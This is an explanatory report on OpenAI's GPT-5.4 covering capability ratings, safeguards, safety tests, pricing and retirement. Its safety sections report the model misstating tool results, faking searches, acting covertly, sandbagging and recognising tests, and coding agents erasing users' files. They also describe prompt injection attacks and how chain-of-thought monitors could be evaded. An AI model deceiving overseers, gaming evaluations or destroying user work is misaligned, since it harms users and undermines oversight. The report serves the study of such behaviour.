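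Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High level because it lacked the necessary "operational consistency". This is a little puzzling, because CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test of consistency and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on it, about the same as GPT-5.4. The two models differ most clearly on the cyber range. OpenAI doesn't state the pass marks in the text of either system card, so outsiders can't tell how close GPT-5.4 came to missing one.

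### How large were the differences on the cyber range?

The cyber range has 15 scenarios. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 73% |

The table may somewhat understate GPT-5.2's ability. OpenAI ran it on only 11 of the 15 scenarios and counted the other four as failures, because early testing suggested that it wouldn't pass them. OpenAI therefore describes its 47% score as a lower bound. GPT-5.4 still did better on the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, passing ten while GPT-5.2 passed seven.

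GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by a single scenario, and that could easily be luck. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is 4%, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 48%

Two equally capable models would then get different results about half the time. One sign of this is that GPT-5.2-Codex passed one scenario that both newer models failed.

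The scoring rule also doesn't show how reliable a model is, because one success in 16 attempts counts as much as 16 successes. This makes sense for ruling out an ability, since an attacker can often try again. But it is less informative about whether a model could work unnoticed, because 15 failed attempts might alert a real defender.

### What outside testers found

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, examined a nearly final version of GPT-5.4 before release. Irregular ran the model at xhigh reasoning effort and allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge. On short challenges that each test one skill, GPT-5.4 succeeded 88% of the time in simulated network attacks, 73% in finding and using software flaws, and 48% in avoiding detection.

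Irregular's longer scenarios require the model to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11, while GPT-5.2 solved one. Irregular took this as evidence of greater ability in long operations. But GPT-5.4's average success rate was 11%, or about one success in four attempts on the five scenarios it solved and none on the other six. In April, OpenAI gave the average as 9% without explaining the change.

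The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tested GPT-5.4, and OpenAI published the results for comparison when it released GPT-5.5. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 52.4% with one attempt and 71.4% with five. The margins of error were nearly 20 points in each direction. GPT-5.4 didn't complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

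That simulation had no defensive software, so GPT-5.4 probably couldn't have automated a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. But a model can also be rated High if it automates finding and exploiting important flaws, and GPT-5.4's results were stronger there, so OpenAI's uncertainty about the rating seems reasonable.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI tests mainly for biological knowledge and uses the results to rate chemistry too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. Most of the questions are about troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments, which beginners often don't know how to do even with written instructions.

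| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.9% | 50.4% | 22.1% (median) |
| Open-ended questions about published protocols | 36.7% | 42.5% | 54% (consensus) |
| Unwritten knowledge, multiple choice | 74.3% | 65.0%, or 83.8% counting refusals | 80% (consensus) |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 32.8% | 35.8%, or 38.9% counting refusals | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

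GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high as the median expert on virology troubleshooting. The open-ended questions describe a standard procedure containing a serious mistake, along with the failed result, and the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. On these, GPT-5.4 scored well below the experts' consensus score but about level with their median of 42%.

Refusals make the other two results harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 seems to do worse than GPT-5 on questions about unwritten knowledge, but it refused or only partly answered many of them. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts these responses as correct, since someone might find a way around the refusals. The assumption is cautious because the model may not have known all the answers.

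None of these tests measures whether a beginner could do the laboratory work. On March 17, OpenAI discussed a randomized trial that did. One group of novices had internet access, and the other also had AI models from several companies, up to and including GPT-5. In the main test, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the work, versus 6.6% of those without it. Across the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.42 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

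OpenAI concluded that GPT-5, which it had treated as High since release, had not reached that level. It rated GPT-5.4 mini below High because its abilities were similar to GPT-5's. OpenAI kept the High rating for its more capable models, including GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 scored only 3 to 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 on the three tests where refusals have little or no effect on the comparison. The laboratory trial shows that good answers to exam questions may not help a novice much in the lab, but its estimate is too uncertain to show that AI gives no help. OpenAI reported no such trial of GPT-5.4 itself, so the model's biology rating is also a precaution.

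### Could GPT-5.4 do an AI engineer's job?

OpenAI used three tests of AI research work:

- Monorepo-Bench asks the model to make real changes to a large collection of OpenAI's own code, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.4 succeeded 59.3% of the time, slightly more often than earlier models.
- MLE-Bench uses 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The model has to design, build and train a system good enough for at least a bronze medal. GPT-5.4 did significantly better than the earlier models OpenAI compared it with.
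- OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model receives the code and experimental records and has to explain the cause. GPT-5.4 scored 4.2%, less than one problem out of 20. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 8.3%.

OpenAI said these results ruled out GPT-5.4 performing at the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. It didn't explain how it weighed the three tests, but the last one is the strongest evidence. GPT-5.4 could often complete a well-defined task, but it could rarely work out why a large project had gone wrong, which is a big part of an engineer's job.

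Still, 4.2% probably exaggerates the gap. Each problem had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day, so a single mid-career engineer might fail many of them too. OpenAI gave no score for individual engineers. In April, it introduced an easier test based on 41 bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's.

The tests also don't directly measure how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is the framework's criterion. A model that can't do an engineer's whole job might still save every researcher several hours a week. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, but a study of its own staff would have been better evidence.

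### The cybersecurity safeguards

Much cybersecurity knowledge is "dual-use", meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. A company checking whether its server is vulnerable may ask the same question as someone planning to break into it. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.4 to help with most security work but refuse clearly harmful requests, such as requests to write malware or steal passwords.

On difficult prompts taken from real use, GPT-5.4 followed these rules 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2. On artificial prompts, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, at 98.7% compared with 99.3%. OpenAI chose hard cases for both sets, so the failure rates in ordinary use should be lower.

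A two-stage monitor checks conversations in case the model's training fails. A fast program first identifies content about cybersecurity, so that a slower model only has to examine that content. The slower model then reasons about how dangerous the response is and whether the user may see it.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account. Repeated warnings from the monitor can lead to an automated investigation and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict access to the model's security abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

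Legitimate defenders can apply for fewer restrictions through a program that OpenAI launched in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Applicants must verify their identity. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the program's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software without its source code. OpenAI initially limited this version to security companies, organizations and researchers it had vetted.

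### From downgrading users to blocking messages

OpenAI switched GPT-5.3-Codex users it identified as suspicious to a less capable model. For GPT-5.4, it instead blocked individual messages that its monitor classified as high-risk, so a programmer who asked one suspicious question could keep using GPT-5.4 for everything else.

The blocks applied to customers with "Zero Data Retention" who hadn't joined the trusted access program. OpenAI doesn't keep these customers' prompts and answers, which makes misuse harder to investigate. For other customers, OpenAI relied on monitoring and acting against accounts.

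The disadvantage is that the monitor also blocks some legitimate requests, which OpenAI acknowledged at the launch without publishing a rate. When attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than 90% of its blocks would be mistakes.

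OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer guide that now covers newer models, still warns that the system may flag legitimate security work. If a company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, repeated flags may lead OpenAI to temporarily cut off the whole company, including users who did nothing suspicious. Customers can appeal.

### Criticism of OpenAI's approach

The most relevant outside criticism predates GPT-5.4 and concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was more sensible than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. He also worried about the framework's thresholds, especially in cybersecurity.

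The first objection applies to GPT-5.4. The Safety Advisory Group relied on an internal report to find that the cybersecurity safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI published a summary of the report, leaving out details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were strong enough.

Stein-Perlman considered OpenAI's plans for safeguards against misaligned models inadequate too. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI argued that the model had shown no tendency to escape or to sabotage research, and couldn't work independently for long enough to succeed. To support the second claim, OpenAI cited tests such as Terminal-Bench and its experience with similar models, which had trouble sticking to a goal. The experience is more convincing than Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which GPT-5.4 completed 75.1% of the tasks.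 Apollo Research separately tested the model for deception and sabotage. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on safeguards for internal use before more capable models arrived.

### How OpenAI rated later models

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, after it passed 14 of the 15 cyber range scenarios, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. By its release on September 3, Astra had become the company's first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

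## How did GPT-5.4 behave in safety tests?

GPT-5.4 behaved about as well as GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's safety tests. It did better in conversations about self-harm, and it was much better than earlier coding models at protecting a user's files in long sessions. It did worse on graphic violence and on one kind of attack against agents. After the launch, OpenAI researchers found that in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

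The results cover only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-5.4 Pro. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected to this because Pro was probably the world's best model for many dangerous tasks.

### Disallowed content

OpenAI forbids its models to produce certain content, such as harassment or help with crimes. It tests them on difficult conversations from real use, in which its earlier models hadn't given ideal answers. The score is the share of answers that contain nothing forbidden. When OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card in April, it repeated GPT-5.4's scores but changed many of GPT-5.2's:

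| Category | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.2, April | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 92.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Self-harm | 95.3% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Graphic violence | 90.9% | 87.7% | 83.1% |
| Hate | 97.9% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Harassment | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |

In March, OpenAI called the improvements on nonviolent crime and self-harm statistically significant and described the two models as otherwise about equal. The gain on nonviolent crime almost disappears in the April figures. GPT-5.1's score in that category also rose, from 83.7% to 99.0%, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the grading, though it gave no specific explanation.

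GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 in six of the nine categories in the March figures, but in only four in the April figures. It scored lower on violence in both.

In another test, a simulated user reacts to the model's answers over a whole conversation and tries to get it to break the rules. The user might first describe feeling lonely and later ask the model to agree that no friend could understand them as well as it does. GPT-5.4 followed the rules in 98.5% of its messages on emotional reliance, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2. It also improved on mental health, from 97.5% to 98.5%, and on self-harm, from 95.5% to 97.7%.

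GPT-5.4 was slightly better than GPT-5.2 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. OpenAI had just replaced its old jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several messages. The two models did about equally well on forbidden requests that included images and on a test of whether answers contain harmful stereotypes when the user has a typically male or female name.

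### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.4 would break the rules in ordinary use. It took recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying information, deleted GPT-5.2's last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. An automated grader checked the new answers, and GPT-5.4 scored above 99.9% in all 11 categories.

These scores are so much higher because most people never ask for anything forbidden. On harassment, GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the hard prompts, which test how it handles difficult requests, but on only 0.047% of the replayed conversations, which indicate how often users are likely to get a forbidden answer. The two rates would be consistent if about one conversation in 450 were as difficult as the hard prompts and the model never failed on the rest.

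The replay estimates are forecasts, so OpenAI could check them after the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26. The table gives the number of forbidden answers per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4, forecast at launch | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
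| Sexual content | 89 | 47 | 110 |
| Harassment | 56 | 47 | 63 |
| Hate | 18 | 20 | 39 |
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 10 | 32 |
| Graphic violence | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The launch forecasts were too low in 10 of the 11 categories. OpenAI had expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5.2 in eight categories, but in real use it did worse in eight. The rates are tiny, and some of the differences could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often vary more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next.

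The researchers made the replays more realistic in April, before they looked at the real results. The revised forecasts correctly predicted whether GPT-5.4 would do better or worse than GPT-5.2 in seven of the nine categories that the hard prompts also cover. The hard prompts also predicted seven correctly, including the improvement on self-harm and the decline on violence. Over three model releases, though, the replays correctly predicted 12 of 13 large changes, compared with seven for the hard prompts.

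Williams and colleagues also looked for deceptive behavior. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's results in 207 of every 100,000 answers, compared with 65 for GPT-5.2. In 322 answers per 100,000, it presented something as true although its chain of thought indicated otherwise, up from 268. But it asked for needless confirmation less often, in 18 answers per 100,000, down from 45.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Even the revised replays predicted fewer than two cases per 100,000 answers, but there were 35. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the replays and the real ChatGPT, such as in how the tools worked.

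OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that its method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss a very rare but catastrophic failure. The ChatGPT study also left out Codex, the API, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about how GPT-5.4 behaves as an agent.

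### Prompt injection

An agent that reads someone's email may come across a message telling it to forward their invoices to a stranger. OpenAI tests whether its models ignore such instructions in two places. One is data from connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and the other is the results of function calls, which a model uses to run a developer's tools. The scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted:

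| Where the attack was | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Function calls | 99.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 therefore fell for about a tenth as many attacks through connectors but more than five times as many through function calls. OpenAI called the second change a slight regression. It could still matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If each of 50 different attacks had an independent 2.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

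1 − 0.978⁵⁰ ≈ 67%

Real attacks could succeed more often than this. OpenAI took both sets of attacks from the data it had used for training, and it warned that the scores don't show how well the model would handle new kinds of attack. It had given a similar warning with GPT-5.2, writing that such tests overstate a model's resistance because they include only known attacks.

In April, OpenAI reported only the connector test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, lower than GPT-5.4. Neither score is high enough for a developer to rely on the model alone, so an agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't also be able to send private data anywhere.

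### Protecting the user's files

A coding agent can destroy a user's work even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Codex changes five files while the programmer edits a sixth, and the programmer then asks it to undo its changes. If Codex resets the whole folder to its earlier state, it also erases the programmer's edits.

OpenAI has a general test of whether a model avoids this kind of accident, and a harder one in which the model has to undo its own work after a long session:

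| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 76% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Preserved the user's work in long sessions | 18% | 8% | 53% | 57% |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 9% | 1% | 18% | 52% |

On the general test, GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex. In long sessions it did much better, probably because OpenAI trained it specifically for them. The improvement looks bigger because GPT-5.3-Codex had done worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, but GPT-5.4's 53% is still almost three times GPT-5.2-Codex's score.

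GPT-5.4 still failed to preserve the user's work in almost half of these sessions. OpenAI made them difficult on purpose, so losses should be rarer in ordinary use, but people who let an agent work for hours in a folder they are also editing would be safer saving their changes somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Deception and sabotage

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer or user wouldn't want. It counts an action as covert if the model deliberately misrepresents or hides something that users or developers would consider important. In its tests, a nearly final version of GPT-5.4 acted covertly about 1% of the time when the instructions didn't push it hard towards a goal, which was about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex and lower than GPT-5.2.

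Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* details a test in which the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and honest figures could get its organization shut down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs. When the instructions added that only the goal mattered, the rate rose to 21%. GPT-5.4's 1% is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under instructions like these, which a careless developer could easily write.

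Apollo saw no attempts by GPT-5.4 to secretly undermine its developers, for example by disabling oversight or copying itself elsewhere. Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. GPT-5.4 sandbagged only when it had an explicit goal that a low score would serve. Its accuracy then fell by six percentage points, a drop similar to that of earlier models.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.56 on a measure of how well a model can carry out sabotage, similar to GPT-5.2 and well below GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88. The score doesn't measure how often a model chooses to sabotage. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists sabotage among the behaviors with "low rates". On several hard tasks, GPT-5.4 did better than the human testers. The tests used a simple simulation and didn't show whether the model could hide what it had done.

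### Did GPT-5.4 know it was being tested?

GPT-5.4's chain of thought identified the situation as a test in 21.3% of Apollo's samples, a higher rate than for earlier models. This makes the good results less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't identify a situation as a test.

If GPT-5.4 behaved better only in the samples where it mentioned a test, the effect on Apollo's results would be small. Even if those samples contained no deception, a 1% average deception rate would mean a rate of about 1.3% in the others. The bigger problem is that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

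Williams and colleagues found evidence that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test without saying so. Its chain of thought mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 27% of its attempts at a set of scheming tests. But when the researchers showed the finished transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether they came from a test, the copies said yes for more than 99.9% of them, compared with only 5% of real ChatGPT conversations.

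OpenAI reported in March 2026 that recognizing a test had affected how often o3, an older reasoning model, misbehaved. Apollo Research at first suspected a similar effect in GPT-5, but found no consistent link when it looked at each test separately. GPT-5.4's sandbagging results are more worrying because its transcripts suggest that it often recognized the test and then decided not to manipulate its score, so it may have behaved well partly because it was being tested.

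In real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested in only about two of every 100,000 answers. Replayed conversations are similarly hard for a model to recognize as tests, which is a major advantage of the method. But in most ordinary conversations, a model has nothing to gain from serious deception, so OpenAI still needs artificial scenarios like Apollo's.

According to Forkast, Apollo found that the recognition rate in later models fell from 43% for a test version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognized fewer tests, or that it wrote about them less often.

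### Can people still read its reasoning?

Much of this evidence depends on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is useful for oversight. To solve a hard problem, a model has to keep track of intermediate results, and current models do this in their reasoning text. A model planning something complicated and harmful would therefore probably have to write part of the plan down. Developers also mostly reward the final result and not the reasoning, so the model has less incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Models that cheat on a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

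A second AI model can read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alarm before the agent acts. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this safeguard by training models to produce nicer-looking reasoning or by switching to designs that reason without words. The second model could also miss harmful actions that need little reasoning, and a future model might learn to hide its intentions.

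OpenAI used 13 tests in 24 simulated settings to measure how well a monitor could detect certain behavior from GPT-5.4's reasoning. The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and leaves alone 80% of harmless ones would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. GPT-5.4's average score was lower than GPT-5's, with drops on health questions with missing evidence, questions involving remembered information about the user, and impossible tasks. But its score rose to nearly 100% on tests of harmful behavior by agents.

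OpenAI blamed the tests for part of the fall. In the health test, the question may contain a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint affected the answer. GPT-5.4 sometimes discussed the hint openly, and the monitor correctly reported that the model had used it. But the hint hadn't made the diagnosis more accurate, so the test counted the report as a false alarm. The memory test had a similar problem, because the remembered information changed the answers too subtly for the grader to call them biased.

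This explanation is convincing for those two tests, since the reasoning was perfectly readable. It doesn't explain the results on the impossible tasks, where the monitor missed more real cases than it had with GPT-5. OpenAI said it would investigate the overall fall further.

GPT-5.4's reasoning switched unexpectedly between languages less often than GPT-5.3-Codex's, which made it easier to read in that respect. Apollo found such switches in 0.5% of GPT-5.4's samples and 29.5% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

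OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 had little ability to follow users' instructions about how to write its reasoning, which suggests it would have trouble disguising its thoughts from a monitor. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that newer models were becoming harder to monitor, in some ways faster than the institute had expected.

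## What did GPT-5.4 cost, and what has replaced it?

GPT-5.4 cost developers $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 43% and 7% more than GPT-5.2. The price therefore rose much more for jobs that are mostly input than for jobs that are mostly output. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest flagship model for exactly seven weeks. OpenAI has since removed it from ChatGPT, and from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Developers could still use it through the API in mid-November 2026, but by then OpenAI had a newer model that cost less.

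### Prices at launch

OpenAI listed these standard prices per million tokens:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.75 | $2.50 | $21 | $30 |
| Cached input | $0.175 | $0.25 | – | – |
| Output | $14 | $15 | $168 | $180 |

The Pro version's price rose by the same percentages. It costs 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.4 and has no discount for cached input. At that rate, Willison's $1.55 pelican drawing probably used about 8,600 output tokens, which would have cost 13 cents with GPT-5.4.

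Developers could pay half the standard rate ($1.25 for input and $7.50 for output) if they didn't need an immediate answer. They could send requests in a batch and collect the results within a day, or use "Flex" processing, which was slower and sometimes unavailable. Priority processing was faster and cost twice the standard rate. OpenAI charged extra for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

ChatGPT subscribers didn't pay these prices. They pay a monthly fee and have usage limits instead.

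### Could GPT-5.4 still be cheaper to use?

OpenAI said the higher prices reflected better capabilities and that GPT-5.4 needed fewer tokens for many tasks. It called the model its "most token efficient reasoning model yet" but didn't give an overall figure for the savings over GPT-5.2 or promise a lower total bill.

The savings needed to break even depend on the task. Suppose one developer wants a short summary of a long contract, and another wants a program written from a brief description:

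| | Contract summary | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost with GPT-5.2 | $0.203 | $0.284 |
| Cost with GPT-5.4, using as many tokens | $0.280 | $0.305 |
| Increase | 38% | 8% |

For the program, GPT-5.4 breaks even if it produces about 7% fewer output tokens, or roughly 18,600 instead of 20,000. This is quite plausible, because OpenAI bills the chain of thought as output, and a more efficient model can use fewer tokens to reason.

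To match GPT-5.2's cost on the contract, GPT-5.4 would have to use about 28% fewer input and output tokens. But the contract is the same length for both models, and reading it with GPT-5.4 costs $0.25. That is already more than the whole job costs with GPT-5.2, so no answer would be short enough to make up the difference.

An agent can save more by taking fewer steps, because it sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500 at each step, and the API caches everything it has already processed. Twenty steps would cost about $0.37 with GPT-5.2 and $0.48 with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 would also cost about $0.37 if it finished in 16 steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 needed fewer rounds of tool calls than GPT-5.2 on Toolathlon, so some saving of this kind is realistic.

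The more specific figures in OpenAI's launch post don't settle the question. The 47% reduction in tokens on MCP Atlas is the difference between GPT-5.4 with and without tool search, not between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. Many developers would also cut their costs by less than 47%, because tool definitions come near the start of a prompt, where the cached price often applies.

The customer that tested GPT-5.4 on property tax websites reported using about 70% fewer tokens. That would easily outweigh the price increase, but the customer compared GPT-5.4 with unnamed earlier models, which may have had different prices. Mercor said GPT-5.4 cost less to run than its competitors but gave no figures. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from customers it chose to quote, so none of it is an independent measurement of cost per task.

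Developers can compare the two models by running a sample of their own requests through both and dividing each model's total cost by its number of successes. In the agent example, suppose GPT-5.2 succeeds 60% of the time at $0.37 per attempt, and GPT-5.4 succeeds 80% of the time at $0.48. If the developer can detect failures and retry, a success costs an average of $0.62 with GPT-5.2 and $0.60 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is then slightly cheaper per success, even without using fewer tokens per attempt.

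### GPT-5.4 mini and nano

On March 17, 2026, OpenAI released two smaller versions for developers. GPT-5.4 mini was meant for high-volume work that still needed much of the full model's ability, and GPT-5.4 nano for simple, repetitive jobs where speed and cost mattered most. Both supported compaction, but only mini supported tool search and built-in computer use, so it was the better choice for an agent with many tools.

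Mini was also the version ChatGPT's Free and Go users got, but nobody could select it by name, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Enterprise customers could have ChatGPT's automatic model selection use it by default. OpenAI planned to remove an older small model, GPT-5 Thinking mini, from the list of choices 30 days later. Nano was available only through the API.

The Decoder complained that the new small models cost up to four times as much as their GPT-5 equivalents. These were OpenAI's prices per million tokens:

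| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 |

Nano's input price quadrupled and its output price roughly tripled. Mini's input price tripled and its output price slightly more than doubled. All four increases were much larger than the full model's.

They matter most for the high-volume work that small models are meant for. Sorting a million customer messages into categories, with 300 input tokens and 10 output tokens each, would cost $19 with GPT-5 nano, $72.50 with GPT-5.4 nano, $270 with GPT-5.4 mini and $900 with GPT-5.4. If GPT-5 nano already sorted the messages well enough, a company had no reason to switch.

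It could also keep the old model for a while. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to shut down on December 11, 2026. It recommends replacing GPT-5 nano with GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output and would sort the million messages for $35. For GPT-5 mini, it recommends GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 for input and $5 for output, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That is more than GPT-5.4 mini costs, so the price of this middle tier has kept rising.

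### GPT-5.2's exit from ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 Instant, Thinking and Pro from ChatGPT on June 12, 2026, according to its release notes. It had scheduled Thinking's removal for June 5. Existing conversations moved to the corresponding GPT-5.5 model, which had come out by then.

Some subscribers seem to have lost GPT-5.2 slightly earlier. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, two Plus subscribers reported that it was missing after OpenAI simplified the model menu on June 10. But another participant pointed to a help page that seemed to promise GPT-5.2 Thinking until about July 22, 90 days after GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI's list of API shutdowns gave August 10 for a related chat model, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT.

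The person who started the discussion wanted OpenAI to give a warning before retiring a model, even 24 hours ahead, not to keep old models forever. They used GPT-5.5 for work but found it superficial in personal conversations, where they preferred GPT-5.2's humor and way of resolving conflicts, qualities whose loss benchmarks wouldn't show.

### When did GPT-5.4 leave ChatGPT and Codex?

OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from ChatGPT between June 10 and August 20, 2026, probably in the second half of July. The same forum discussion shows that a Plus subscriber could still select it after the menu changed on June 10. In another forum post, *In-product advance notice before model retirement*, which was online by August 20, Olesia described GPT-5.4 as already gone.

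The July estimate is based on OpenAI's general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor comes out. GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT on April 23, so the 90 days ended on July 22. The rule isn't exact, since GPT-5.2 stayed an extra week.

GPT-5.4's users at least got a warning inside ChatGPT. Olesia contrasted this with GPT-5.3, which had disappeared from the menu within a few hours that day, and asked OpenAI to make such warnings standard. OpenAI acknowledged in its reply that release notes might not be enough but made no commitment.

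Codex users kept GPT-5.4 a little longer. On July 31, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini would be unavailable in Codex from August 31 to anyone signed in with ChatGPT. People using Codex with their own API key could keep using both. In the notice, which appears in *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, OpenAI told users to update any saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on the old models.

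By August, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, as the replacement for GPT-5.4, which had been its top model in March. A November notice from OpenAI, reproduced by Releasebot, set December 23 as the target date for removing Terra from Codex, less than four months after GPT-5.4's users had to switch.

### Still available in the API

OpenAI retires models more slowly in the API, because developers build software around a particular model and have to test any replacement. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns included GPT-5.4 nano but not GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI announced on October 1 that it would shut nano down on April 1, 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna instead.

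OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model, so even if it announced GPT-5.4's retirement in December 2026, the model would keep working until at least June 2027. GPT-5.2 wasn't on the November list either, so developers who found GPT-5.4 too expensive could apparently still use the older model.

Companies can also use GPT-5.4 through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from different developers. OpenAI added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 there on June 1, though features vary by region.

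### The models that followed

OpenAI released its next flagship seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and several more before the end of November:

| Released in 2026 | Model | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | Direct successor for complex professional work; in the API a day later |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | A family of three models: Sol for the hardest work, Terra for a balance of ability and cost, Luna for high volumes |
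| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | A new top model for long, complex tasks, at first only for a limited set of organizations |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Complex coding and professional work at a lower price than Astra |
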